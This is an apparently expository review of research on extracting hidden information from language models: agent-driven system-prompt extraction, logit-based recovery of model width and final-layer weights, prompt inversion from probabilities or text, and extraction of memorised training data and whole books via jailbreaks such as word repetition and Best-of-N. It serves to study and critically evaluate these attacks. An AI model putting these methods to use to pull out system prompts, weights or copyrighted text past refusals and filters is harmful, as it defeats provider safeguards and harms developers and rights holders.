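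Claude Code's source code leaked in March 2026 through a file in a public software registry, so the researchers could compare their January extractions with the real text. Their project page, *System Prompt Open* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), reports a match of 85–95%. It also lists two sections missing from one of the extractions, along with about 40% of the detailed rules on code style. An attacker without the source would have had no sign that anything was missing.

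Zheng and colleagues don't name the model that drove the agent in their much larger test on 41 models, and they report no trial with an open model as the attacker. JustAsk therefore doesn't show whether an open model would do as well. Serpa and colleagues ran their agent on an open model, so their test is more direct evidence that an open model can manage this kind of conversation, at least with some human steering.

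### What the 100% success rate counts

The researchers reported success on all 41 targets. The number of conversational turns varied with the type of model:

| Type of target | Number of models | Average turns |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | 12 | 4.8 |
| Open | 23 | 2.4 |
| Fine-tuned versions | 6 | 1.3 |

In the full results, eight of the twelve closed models revealed their system prompts after one request to reflect on their own instructions, as did 33 of the 41 models overall. A few harder cases raised the average, including GPT-5.2-codex, which took a sequence of 11 turns. The division into open and closed models is also unreliable. Zheng and colleagues count Perplexity's Sonar Pro among the open models in their results but call Perplexity Sonar a closed system elsewhere, and their closed group includes Kimi K2 Thinking, whose weights Moonshot AI has published.

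A more serious problem is that the researchers counted an extraction as successful if repeated attempts gave similar enough answers, whether or not these matched the true prompt. By their own grading, 68% of the extractions contained only the model's basic identity and general principles such as being helpful and avoiding harm. Another 29% contained detailed rules and priorities. Only one model (2%), Grok 4.1 Fast, yielded actual prompt text, and its developer, xAI, publishes that prompt.

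Some of the targets may not have had a hidden prompt. The researchers reached them through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers' APIs, where the customer normally writes the system prompt. A model with no system prompt can still consistently describe how its training taught it to behave. The researchers counted Claude Opus 4.5 as a success, though it shared its principles but denied having a document it could quote. They also counted GPT-5.2-codex, which ended by writing templates that the conversation presented as fictional.

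In the plain-language summary for the machine learning conference ICML, Zheng and colleagues write that JustAsk recovered hidden instructions "nearly every time". Even this claim is too strong for the 41-model test. The test does show that most models will talk about their instructions after very little prompting, some in detail.

The tests with known prompts are more informative. The table compares JustAsk with Raccoon's hand-written templates on the same four models and system prompt that Zheng and colleagues used to test PLeak, with three attempts on each model:

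| Target | JustAsk | Raccoon |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (open) | 0.752 | 0.950 |
| Gemini Flash (closed) | 0.812 | 0.941 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (closed) | 0.756 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o (closed) | 0.727 | 0.701 |

JustAsk had the better result only on GPT-4o, and by a small margin. The researchers note that the agent can add Raccoon's templates to its own strategies, which is probably how a competent attacker would use it.

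The researchers also tried JustAsk on finished products. Gemini CLI and Codex CLI are coding tools whose code is public, so their true system prompts were available for comparison. With 15 attempts, JustAsk scored lower than Raccoon on Gemini CLI (0.872 versus 0.919) but higher on Codex CLI (0.671 versus 0.589). It scored between 0.621 and 0.680 on three closed products, Cursor, Perplexity and GitHub's Copilot CLI, but these scores are harder to assess because there are no published prompts to check them against.

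### Long prompts and agents that show only their actions

Many attacks on system prompts date from when a typical prompt was a paragraph about the assistant's role. In *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue that newer products are harder targets for two reasons.

Their system prompts are longer and more like programs. They define tools, set out steps and conditions, and specify the format of the output. An attack may recover the general role and still miss the function names and conditions that make the product work. To test this, Li and colleagues assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity:

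| Level | Contents | Approximate length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Persona | A role | 100 |
| 2. Structured | A role, with an output format or tools | 250 |
| 3. Agentic | A role, output format, tools and multi-step logic | 500 |
| 4. Hardened | Level 3 plus protective instructions | 600 |
| 5. Production | Real prompts combining all of these | 4,000 or more |

GPT-4o generated the simpler prompts, while the level 5 prompts came from commercial deployments and public collections of leaked prompts. An older attack scored steadily lower as the level rose.

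The newer products also show less of what the model writes. A chatbot shows the user the model's reply, but an agent that operates a phone or a web browser may turn the model's text into a tap or a click and discard the rest. Li and colleagues simulated this by showing only the model's final answer, without its reasoning or tool calls, and the older attack did even worse.

Li and colleagues' method, ExtraHerO, starts from a template of a typical system prompt, with places for the role, input, workflow, output format, tools and constraints. It makes a rough draft of the whole prompt, splits it into parts and works on each in turn. For each part, one component of the attacker writes a query, and another reads the reply, revises the draft and notes what still seems to be missing, to guide the next query. Li and colleagues call this note a "text gradient", although it is written criticism and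 needs no access to the target's weights. They don't name the model they used for these steps, so their results don't show whether an open model would be good enough.

A further component decides when to stop. It measures how much new vocabulary each revision adds:

$$IG_i=\frac{|T_i\setminus T_{i-1}|}{|T_{i-1}|}$$

Here $T_i$ is the set of distinct tokens in the draft after step $i$. If a draft has 200 distinct tokens and the next revision adds 12 new ones, the gain is 0.06. This counts as small because it is below 0.15, the threshold that gave the best results. If the gains stay small over several steps and the notes stay much the same, the attacker moves on.

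If a revision instead adds 50 new tokens, a gain of 0.25, while the notes hardly change, the draft is growing without filling the gaps. This suggests that the target is making things up, so the attacker restarts with a different approach.

### How much ExtraHerO recovered

On GPT-4o set up as a chatbot, ExtraHerO's reconstructions averaged 75.1 out of 100 for similarity in meaning, compared with 62.6 for the best earlier method. They also contained 30.9% of the prompts' structural keywords, such as tool names and constraints, compared with 20.0% for the best alternative. But ExtraHerO was worse at recovering the wording than an attack that asks the model to continue from a typical opening, with a ROUGE-L score of 16.5 compared with 19.8.

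One of the published examples is a stock-control bot for a warehouse. ExtraHerO recovered its three functions, the rule that applies when fewer than 10 units remain, and the output format. It also added duties that weren't in the original, such as considering seasonality and regulatory compliance. The reconstruction still got full marks for keywords, because inventing duties doesn't lower that score.

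Li and colleagues then tested six agents that operate screens, again built on GPT-4o. They report average gains over earlier methods of 12.2% in fidelity to the prompt, 34.3% in reproducing the agent's behaviour and 30.5% in usefulness for a later attack. Individual results varied widely. In the table below, the first number in each cell is similarity in meaning and the second is the percentage of keywords recovered. The middle column shows the best earlier result on each measure.

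| Agent | Best earlier result | ExtraHerO |
|---|---|---|
| MobileAgent (phone) | 74.4 / 0.0 | 82.5 / 76.9 |
| AppAgent (phone) | 65.4 / 6.7 | 82.5 / 33.3 |
| BrowserUse (web) | 71.6 / 26.7 | 86.2 / 26.7 |
| SeeAct (web) | 68.4 / 0.0 | 78.0 / 4.0 |
| Agent-S (computer) | 63.8 / 8.7 | 86.8 / 34.6 |
| UFO (computer) | 72.6 / 3.3 | 79.3 / 17.1 |

The similarity of 68.4 for SeeAct may be a copying error, because the method that received it has identical scores for SeeAct and MobileAgent on every measure, to two decimal places.

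Earlier methods often produced text that scored above 60 for similarity but contained none of the agent's keywords. Nie and colleagues found that measures of meaning score vague descriptions too highly, so the keyword scores are probably the better guide. By that measure, ExtraHerO recovered a lot from MobileAgent and almost nothing from SeeAct, which has exceptionally wordy tool descriptions.

The agents read the attacker's queries as text on a web page and typed their replies into a field on it. This shows that an agent with no chat window can leak its system prompt if it can read untrusted pages and type. An agent that could only click would be a much harder target, but Li and colleagues didn't test one.

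Most of ExtraHerO's advantage seems to come from the cycle of criticism and revision. In a test that added the components one at a time, this cycle alone raised similarity from 28.9 to 75.0. Adding both a stopping rule and the step of working through the prompt in stages raised it only to 78.3. Adding the stages without the stopping rule lowered keyword recovery from 17.1% to 13.6%.

Li and colleagues also tested whether an extracted prompt helps with prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides the developer's instructions. On the GPT-4o chatbot, injections succeeded 13.3% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.7% of the time with one extracted by ExtraHerO. However, the researchers also changed the wording of the injection between the two conditions. Even prompts from an earlier method that recovered almost none of the keywords raised the success rate to 40.7%, so much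 of the increase may be due to the new wording.

ExtraHerO did much worse when the system prompt included an instruction not to reveal it. Keyword recovery on GPT-4o fell from 49.9% to 14.6%, about the same as for the attack that asks the model to continue from a typical opening. Li and colleagues hadn't designed the method to get past defences, so an attacker who adapted it might see a smaller drop.

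## Working back from output probabilities and ordinary answers

A system prompt affects every reply, even when the model refuses to recite it. In a process called inversion, an inverter uses this effect to guess the prompt from answers to ordinary questions. Inversion works better when the interface also returns the probabilities behind each reply. Those probabilities can also reveal part of a closed model's weights.

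### Why a model's scores reveal its width

A language model condenses the text it has read into a list of numbers called the hidden state, $h$. Its final layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, $W$, to produce one score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$z=Wh$$

The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The hidden state $h$ is much shorter than the list of scores. In the open LLaMA models, $h$ has between 4,096 and 8,192 entries, while the list has one score for each of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. The length of $h$ is called the model's hidden size, or width.

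Take a toy model with a vocabulary of 5 tokens and a hidden state of 2 numbers:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&1\\2&-1\\1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

An outsider who can see neither $W$ nor $h$ sends three prompts and collects the scores:

$$z_1=(1,1,2,1,-1)\qquad z_2=(2,1,3,3,0)\qquad z_3=(1,3,4,-1,-5)$$

The third list is a mixture of the first two, since $z_3=5z_1-2z_2$. Every later list will also be a mixture of those two, because $W$ has only two columns. The outsider has therefore learned that the hidden state has two entries. The outsider can also work out the rest of a new list from its first two scores. If those are 1 and 3, only the mixture $5z_1-2z_2$ fits, so the other three scores must be 4, −1 and −5.

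Computers round their numbers, so on a real model the mixtures never match exactly. Researchers instead compute singular values, which measure how far the collected lists extend in each independent direction. The singular values for the three lists above are about 8.0, 4.3 and 0. With rounding, the last would be tiny rather than zero, and the outsider would look for a sudden drop in the values. The drop appears only after the outsider has collected more lists than the hidden state has entries. On Pythia 1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, Carlini and colleagues could not identify the width from fewer than 2,048 queries.

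### Recovering the final layer of closed models

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" (2024) tested its method for measuring a model's width on six open models of known width before applying it to OpenAI's closed models. The measurements were off by no more than 1 for five of the six. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, the method gave 757 instead of 768, and the paper found that the model uses only 757 of its dimensions. The open models served only to validate the method, and the attack on a closed model doesn't use one.

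The same calculation recovers the final layer's weights $W$, but only up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix $G$, because $WG$ and $G^{-1}h$ give the same scores as $W$ and $h$. For example, doubling every weight in $W$ and halving every entry in $h$ leaves the scores unchanged. To check their accuracy, the researchers found the $G$ that best aligned their result with the true weights.

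OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let customers add a bias to the scores of tokens they chose. An attacker could use a large enough bias to bring an unlikely token into the top five, then subtract the bias's effect to recover the token's original log-probability. Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gave the full set of log-probabilities.

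With OpenAI's permission, the researchers attacked five closed models that were available on January 1, 2024:

| Model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the final layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

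OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were right. The researchers extracted the final layer only from ada and babbage, to protect the other models' weights. In their abstract, they estimate that extracting this layer from "gpt-3.5-turbo" would cost under $2,000, but that figure is for the instruct version. Their estimate for the chat version is four times as high. In their summary, the researchers doubt that anyone could extend the method to a whole model, because it fails if there is even one nonlinear step between layers.

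Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, exploited the same constraint at about the same time. They estimated the width of gpt-3.5-turbo at about 4,096, using less than $1,000 in queries. Carlini and colleagues had agreed not to publish their own figure, so their paper can't be used to check this estimate. Finlayson and colleagues also used the toy model's second benefit, calculating that a full list of probabilities for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo takes about 25,000 API calls at first, but only about 800 once the attacker has enough lists to fill in the missing values.

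These results predate changes that Google and OpenAI had made to their interfaces by March 2024, mainly restrictions on queries that combined a bias with log-probabilities. The changes made the attack much more expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic had never let customers add a bias, so its models weren't vulnerable.

The constraint is still useful to auditors because each model has its own set of possible score lists, which works as a signature. Finlayson and colleagues propose using this signature to check which model an interface is really serving and whether the provider has changed the model without notice. *Token Rankings are Unforgeable Language Model Signatures* (2026) extends the idea to interfaces that hide the scores but show the order of the tokens, which also works as a signature if the visible ranking is long enough.

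### How much of the prompt the probabilities contain

The hidden state has to summarise the whole text so far, including any system prompt. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues tested whether this summary keeps more than the next token requires. They replaced one word near the start of each of 100 Wikipedia texts with a synonym. Many tokens later, the swap had almost no effect on which tokens were likely, but it still changed the exact probabilities in many small ways, mostly among tokens the model would almost never choose.

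In a later experiment with images, *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), researchers showed pictures to three open models and asked for one-word answers to questions such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. They trained simple classifiers on the scores the models gave to candidate words for that answer. From the scores for "yes" and "no", the classifiers could mostly recover things that affected the answer, such as blur. With more of the top scores, they could also predict the sphere's size and material, which nobody had asked about.

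Recovering a whole text is harder than recovering one property of it. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) recovered whole texts from the hidden states of GPT-2, an open model, by using gradients to search for an input that would produce the same states. They concluded that these states are as sensitive as the original text. Their method requires the target's weights, so attackers who lack them train an inverter instead.

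### Training an inverter on probabilities

Morris and colleagues trained T5-base, a small open model with 222 million weights, to reconstruct a prompt from a target model's probabilities for the first token of its reply. They collected 2.33 million prompts, ran them through the target model and recorded these probabilities. T5 has an encoder that reads an input and a decoder that writes text in response. The encoder normally reads words, so they cut each list of 32,000 log-probabilities into 42 pieces and converted each piece into the form T5 uses for a word.

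The main targets were the open models Llama 2 7B and its chat version. On new prompts from the same collection, the inverter reconstructed 27% of the plain model's prompts exactly and 23% of the chat model's. Token F1, which measures the overlap between the tokens of the guess and those of the true prompt, averaged 78 out of 100 for the plain model and 76 for the chat model.

The inverter's main advantage over hand-written requests to repeat the prompt is that it still works when the model refuses such requests. On the plain model, the best request recovered 36.5% of prompts exactly and beat the inverter. On the chat model, which was also instructed to keep its prompt private, none of the 20 requests recovered any prompt exactly. The inverter lost only a few points because it doesn't need the model to comply. It uses the probabilities of whatever the model would have replied anyway, even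 if that reply is a refusal. A provider can't train a model to withhold this information the way it trains one to refuse, unless it makes the replies depend less on the prompt.

Using a larger target doesn't seem to help either. Across the different sizes of GPT-2, Morris and colleagues could reconstruct prompts about equally well.

The method's biggest weakness is that it needs probabilities. When the researchers removed some of them, reconstruction stayed poor until they had restored almost all of them. An interface that shows only the top 5 or 20 tokens therefore provides far too little information for this inverter to reconstruct the input, although it may reveal a single property of it. An attacker could estimate the missing probabilities by sampling many replies, but much of the information is in unlikely tokens, which almost never appear in samples.

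### Combining several steps of a reply

A single list of probabilities may contain little about the later parts of a prompt. Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, therefore recorded the probabilities at many steps of a reply. Full lists would have been too large, but the low-rank constraint let them compress each one without losing information. If $w_i$ is row $i$ of $W$, then

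$$\log p_i-\log p_j=z_i-z_j=(w_i-w_j)\cdot h$$

because the total that softmax divides by is the same for both tokens and cancels out. Each difference between two log-probabilities is thus a linear equation in the hidden state. With as many independent differences as $h$ has entries, an attacker has everything in $h$, mixed by an unknown matrix as before. The inverter can learn to read the mixed version. For gpt-3.5-turbo, the researchers put the requirement at about 4,600 log-probabilities per step instead of 100,277, so 21 steps would cost less than one full list.

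They called the method PILS and again used T5-base as the inverter and 2 million prompts for training. The table shows the percentage of prompts it recovered exactly from the open Llama 2 Chat 7B, alongside the best earlier result for each type of prompt:

| Test prompts | Best earlier method | PILS |
|---|---|---|
| Same collection as the training prompts | 23.4 | 51.1 |
| Requests for code | 16.9 | 60.5 |
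| Conversations about helpful and harmful requests | 6.6 | 13.0 |

Longer replies helped even when the inverter had trained on shorter ones. An inverter trained on 16 steps recovered 23% of the code prompts from 16 steps of a reply and 57% from 32. Nazir and colleagues think this is because models tend to echo their prompts as they write. In one example, the word "afraid" in the prompt became recoverable after the model had written "fear". But some words became recoverable though nothing similar had appeared in the reply.

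A model's training offers some protection. Chat models learn not to repeat their input word for word, which gives the inverter less information. The newer open model Llama 3 Instruct was harder to invert than Llama 2 Chat, with at most 33% of its prompts recovered exactly. The researchers suspect this is because Llama 3 Instruct had more thorough safety training.

### Using only ordinary answers

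Most closed products return text without probabilities. *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2024) introduces output2prompt, an inverter designed for this case. It takes 64 answers generated from the same hidden prompt. Each answer contains a little information about the prompt, and comparing them helps separate features that come from the prompt from those that are due to chance.

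T5's encoder normally compares every word of its input with every other word, so the memory it needs grows with the square of the input's length. Zhang and colleagues had it encode each answer separately, so that only the decoder processed all 64 together. This barely changed accuracy in their test and allowed them to train the inverter in four hours on a single graphics card, with 30,000 prompts instead of 2 million.

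On the open Llama 2 Chat 7B, output2prompt recovered 21% of prompts exactly, with a token F1 of 79.5. Morris and colleagues got similar results from full probabilities, but output2prompt used 64 answers to the same prompt, which give the attacker much more material than one answer.

To extract hidden system prompts, Zhang and colleagues got their 64 answers by asking an application four ordinary questions about itself and its uses. A filter for suspicious queries would not flag these questions, and a filter that checks the replies for the prompt's wording would probably miss most of them. Morris and colleagues had suggested that the one foolproof defence was to return only text and set the temperature to zero, so that the same query always gets the same answer. This probably isn't enough to protect a system prompt, because the attacker can vary the question.

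### Moving an inverter from an open model to a closed one

Training an inverter on a closed model means paying the provider for every example. Training PILS on 2 million prompts, with 16-step replies and 4,600 log-probabilities per step, takes almost 150 billion values, far more than anyone could realistically collect through an interface that returns a few at a time. The usefulness of an open model therefore depends on whether an inverter trained on it also works on other models.

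All three groups tested this with inverters trained on Llama 2 Chat 7B. The table gives token F1 on prompts from the same collection:

| Inverter | On Llama 2 Chat 7B | On other models |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | 75.8 | 43.6 (Llama 2 Chat 13B), 43.1 (Llama 2 Chat 70B) |
| Nazir and colleagues, 16 steps | 84.2 | 47.4 (Llama 2 13B), 37.7 (Mistral 7B Instruct) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 79.5 | 61.5 (GPT-3.5), 61.0 (Mistral 7B Instruct), 57.7 (Gemma 2B) |

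GPT-3.5 is the only closed model in the table. The inverters that use probabilities lost much of their accuracy even on larger models from the same family as their original target. The first of these inverters could not work on a model with a different vocabulary. Nazir and colleagues addressed this by using the tokens that both vocabularies share to find a hidden state of the original target that would give similar probabilities, but the result on Mistral was poor. They suspect that their inverter learns details specific to its original target, while an inverter that is given only text has to learn more general patterns.

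The text-based inverter is thus the best evidence that an open model can help someone recover a closed model's prompt. Without training on GPT-3.5, it reconstructed 9% of that model's prompts exactly, but those prompts were short and came from the same collection as its training data. When it was tested on conversations people had shared from ChatGPT, with Llama 2 Chat again as the target, its token F1 fell to 29.5 and it reconstructed almost none of the prompts exactly.

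Zhang and colleagues emphasise a different measure, the cosine similarity between the meanings of the two prompts, which stayed above 92 out of 100 on every new target in this test. High scores on this measure are as easy to get here as in the tests of conversational extraction. Hand-written requests that recovered no prompt exactly still averaged about 86. Nazir and colleagues left the measure out because nearly everything scores highly on it.

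### Working from a single answer

A customer of a web service can easily collect 64 answers, because they can put as many questions as they like to the same system prompt. *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025) also considers an attacker inside a distributed system, where several computers run a model together. This attacker sees one output from another person's prompt and cannot ask for more.

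Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, tried to recover a prompt from a single answer. Their first target was Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model. They had it generate text starting from each token in its vocabulary, reversed that text and used it to train a new model of the same design from scratch. The new model learned to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on 400 real prompts and replies, it could read a reply backwards and continue into the prompt.

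Suhail and colleagues report an exact-match score of 64.8 on 100 test prompts, compared with 25.4 for their version of output2prompt. They define an exact match as a prompt identical to the original, which would have a token F1 of 100, so the average F1 should be at least 64.8. They report 63.6, so at least one of the measures must differ from their description of it. Output2prompt did slightly better than the new method on ROUGE-L and on similarity of meaning.

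The inverter also had trouble with other targets. Its exact-match score fell to 17 on replies from the open Llama 2 7B Chat, and Suhail and colleagues report a large drop on the closed GPT-4o. They attribute this partly to differences in how the models divide text into tokens. The reconstructions still resembled the originals in meaning, but for the reasons above, that is weak evidence. Other researchers have applied inversion to hidden reasoning, which a later section covers.

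### System prompts, long prompts and rare names

The best inversion results are for short user prompts, but Zhang and colleagues also trained a separate version of output2prompt for system prompts, to target the closed GPT-3.5. They had no large collection of real system prompts, so they asked GPT-3.5 to write 26,000 from the names and descriptions of apps in OpenAI's GPT Store. On new prompts of this kind, the inverter had a token F1 of 73.8. It also worked fairly well on the closed GPT-4, scoring 61.1, and on several large open models.

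It did much worse on prompts that people had written, with a token F1 of 37.6 on 29 real prompts from the GPT Store and 28.8 on a public collection of role descriptions. Nazir and colleagues tested PILS on similar material, using the open Llama 2 Chat, and got 34.1 and 38.3. Training on 50 examples of each kind raised these scores to 43.7 and 50.7. The hand-written requests that failed to recover any prompt exactly from Llama 2 Chat had averaged 25. Nazir and colleagues think better training data would help a lot, and call for a large collection of genuine system prompts.

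Zhang and colleagues tested whether an inexact reconstruction would still be good enough to copy an application by asking GPT-4o whether each reconstructed prompt was likely to produce outputs similar to the original's. The answer was yes for 76% of the real GPT Store prompts. But they found these answers unreliable, and they did not build the copied applications and compare how they behaved.

The inverter loses much of the content of long prompts. It was trained on prompts of around 200 tokens and wrote about 200 tokens whatever the length of the original. When the originals averaged 433 tokens, its reconstructions averaged 204, and token F1 fell from 74.5 to 61.8. Cosine similarity fell only from 97.8 to 97.4, although more than half the length was missing. The prompts in these tests were all much shorter than a current agent's system prompt.

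Inversion also can't recover an instruction that has no effect on the answers the attacker collects. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a prompt that makes the model act as a historian until the user types a particular keyword, and as a technology forecaster afterwards. Unless the attacker types the keyword, the answers contain no sign of the second role. Inversion is also unlikely to recover the exact wording of examples that a developer includes in a prompt to show the model what to do.

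Errors in names are more misleading. In one test by Morris and colleagues, the prompt asked about John Steinbeck, *Of Mice and Men* and the Nobel Prize. The inverter produced an almost identical question about J.D. Salinger, *The Catcher in the Rye* and the Pulitzer Prize, and changed the publication year to match the wrong book. It had recovered the form of the question but filled in the details from what it had learned in training, so the result was fluent and consistent but false. An auditor who sees a customer's name, a price or a password in an inverted prompt should assume that it may be invented.

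## Drawing out memorised training text

Unlike a system prompt, training text is stored only in the model's weights, if at all, so the attacker has to find an input that makes the model write it out. How often this works depends partly on what counts as memorising a passage.

### Testing whether a model has memorised a passage

The standard test gives the model the first 50 tokens of a 100-token passage known to be in its training data and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. If it does, Nasr and colleagues call the passage "discoverably" memorised. Only someone who already has the passage can run this test. They call a passage "extractably" memorised if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model produce it.

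A passage can meet one definition but not the other. Of 5,010 passages that the open model GPT-Neo 6B could complete from their true openings, the researchers found 1,799 in the hundreds of billions of tokens it had generated from random pieces of Wikipedia text. They also found 618 passages in that output that the model had failed to complete from their openings.

Chance may explain some of these failures. The standard test usually takes the most likely token at every step, so each passage gets a single yes or no. A model that samples its tokens may produce the true continuation only occasionally. If one sample succeeds with probability $q$, the chance of at least one success in $n$ independent samples is

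$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q=1\%$, 100 samples give a 63% chance of success and 300 give 95%. So a passage that fails the one-shot test may still be very likely to come out if an attacker asks 300 times. An auditor can use the same formula to interpret a failed extraction. If 300 samples produce nothing, $q$ is probably below 1%, but it could still be 0.1%, and an attacker who took 3,000 samples would then have a 95% chance of success.

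Anyone who has the weights can compute $q$ directly as the product of the token probabilities, without sampling. Because these probabilities multiply, a long passage can rarely be extracted in one attempt. If the model gives every correct token a probability of 99%, it completes 50 tokens correctly about 60% of the time, but 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. Researchers who want a whole book therefore ask for it in pieces.

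An exact match is also too strict a test for a text that long, because one changed comma would make a copied chapter fail. Researchers instead measure approximate overlap, often by counting the words in matching stretches of some minimum length. If the minimum is too low, stock phrases count as memorised text. Nasr and colleagues checked news articles written after the training data was collected and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from quotations. They doubled this to set their minimum at 50 tokens.

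### How alignment training hid ChatGPT's memorised text

In 2023, the closed model behind ChatGPT, gpt-3.5-turbo, seemed to have memorised very little. OpenAI had given it alignment training, which teaches a model to act as a helpful assistant and decline some requests. Nasr and colleagues gave it random snippets of text to continue and collected 50 million tokens of output. They had no access to OpenAI's training data, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of text from four public training collections. Only 0.02% of the tokens were part of a 50-token sequence that also appeared in those collections. The figure was 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related closed model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation.

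The researchers then found that the chat model stopped behaving like a chatbot if they asked it to repeat a single word forever. After a few hundred repetitions, it began producing other text. Much of this was nonsense, but some was copied word for word from the training data. The model produced memorised text about 150 times as often with this prompt as with ordinary ones.

The researchers recovered about ten thousand passages for $200, the longest over 4,000 characters. They examined 15,000 outputs for personal information such as phone numbers and email addresses, and found memorised examples in 16.9%. These counts are probably too low, because the public collections didn't contain everything OpenAI had used. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 of the outputs, they found 150 on the web but only 70 in their own collection.

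In a follow-up test, the researchers gave the chat model all but the last 50 tokens of each of the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered, and asked for the rest. It completed 3.5% of them exactly, while the instruct version completed 75%. Alignment training had therefore made the text harder to extract without removing it, and a provider who relied on the standard test would have wrongly concluded that the chat model retained almost none of the text.

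Nasr and colleagues couldn't see inside ChatGPT, so they looked for an explanation in an open model, LLaMA 7B. During training, a special marker separates documents, and a model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. In LLaMA 7B, a word repeated many times came to have nearly the same internal effect as the marker for the start of a text. ChatGPT may therefore have behaved as if a new document were beginning. This is only an analogy, since LLaMA 7B also drifted away from the word after many repetitions but did not produce training text.

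### What OpenAI changed

The researchers found the flaw on July 11, 2023, reported it to OpenAI on August 30 and waited 90 days before publishing. Around the time of publication, OpenAI began to reject prompts that repeated a single token many times. ChatGPT also started flagging requests to repeat a word forever as violations of its rules, as 404 Media reported in *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service Violation*.

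The first filter did not cover repeated sequences of more than one token. *Bye Bye Bye* (Breitenbach and Wood, 2024) describes how Dropbox's security team used such sequences to extract memorised text from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Dropbox reported this on January 24, 2024, and by January 29 OpenAI had widened the filter to cover them. Both versions of the filter blocked a type of prompt but left the memorised text in the weights, where a different method might still reach it.

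Several of the same researchers soon reported two other attacks, which undo a model's alignment and recover thousands of training examples (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*). One attack fine-tunes a production model so that it goes back to simply continuing text. The passages this attack recovered were short, though, and the threat to a publisher depends more on whether someone can extract a whole book.

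### Whole books from four closed models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tried to extract memorised books from the closed models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 between mid-August and mid-September 2025. They gave each model the first sentence or so of a book, and no other text from it, and asked for a word-for-word continuation. If the reply was close enough to the true text, they kept asking for more until the model returned a refusal or an end-of-book message, or the query budget ran out.

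Gemini and Grok complied without any special technique. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused at first, so the researchers used a published jailbreak called Best-of-N, in which a script makes random changes to the wording and spelling of a request until the model complies. They allowed up to 10,000 attempts per book.

Their measure of success was strict. A program found the stretches of words that the output shared with the book in the same order, joined stretches separated by only a few words, and discarded any result shorter than 100 words. If $m$ is the number of matching words that remain and $|B|$ is the length of the book, the share recovered is

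$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

For *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, the results were as follows. The costs cover only the requests to continue.

| Target (all closed) | Jailbreak attempts | Share of book recovered | Longest passage (words) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |
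| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also reproduced at least 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. Even GPT-4.1's 4% comes to about 3,200 words.

The book in the table is an extreme case. The researchers tried thirteen books, and most experiments on those in copyright recovered 10% or less of the text. For one novel, *The Duchess War*, extraction got no further than the opening on any of the four models. As a check, the researchers also tried a novel published on July 31, 2025, after all four models' training data ended. As expected, extraction failed on every model.

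The table doesn't show which model has memorised the most, because each figure comes from the most successful run and the researchers chose different settings for each model. GPT-4.1's low score reflects its refusals, which usually came at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers started again at each chapter and retried after refusals, they recovered more text, but they also had to supply the first sentence of every chapter. They regard their figures as loose lower bounds on what the models have memorised.

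GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* had the right characters, a scene like the one in the novel, and plausible prose, but none of it matched the novel's text under the strict measure. An auditor without the book to hand could easily have mistaken it for memorised text.

Jailbreaking a model and spending $120 on queries is an impractical way to pirate a novel, but whether models can reproduce their training text matters in copyright cases. In two American lawsuits, against Anthropic and Meta, judges found in 2025 that training on books could be fair use, and both noted that the plaintiffs had not shown that the models reproduced much of their work. A German court ruled against OpenAI in a case about memorised text, and OpenAI appealed.

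Ahmed and colleagues told the four providers about their results on September 9, 2025. When the 90-day disclosure period ended in December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. All four models now have successors, and these results don't measure how much memorised text the newer models would reproduce.

### Books from open models

Most of the thirteen books came from earlier work on open models. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) ran more than 3,000 experiments on 200 books and 14 open models. They found that most models had not memorised most of the books, either whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which had memorised several books completely. Given the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, it reproduced almost the whole book.

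Llama's output was also the same every time. Because the researchers had the weights, they could use beam search, which keeps several likely continuations at each step instead of committing to one token. The interfaces to closed models don't offer this, so Ahmed and colleagues had to use what the provider's own procedure returned. A refusal, a filter or a server error could end a run at any point.

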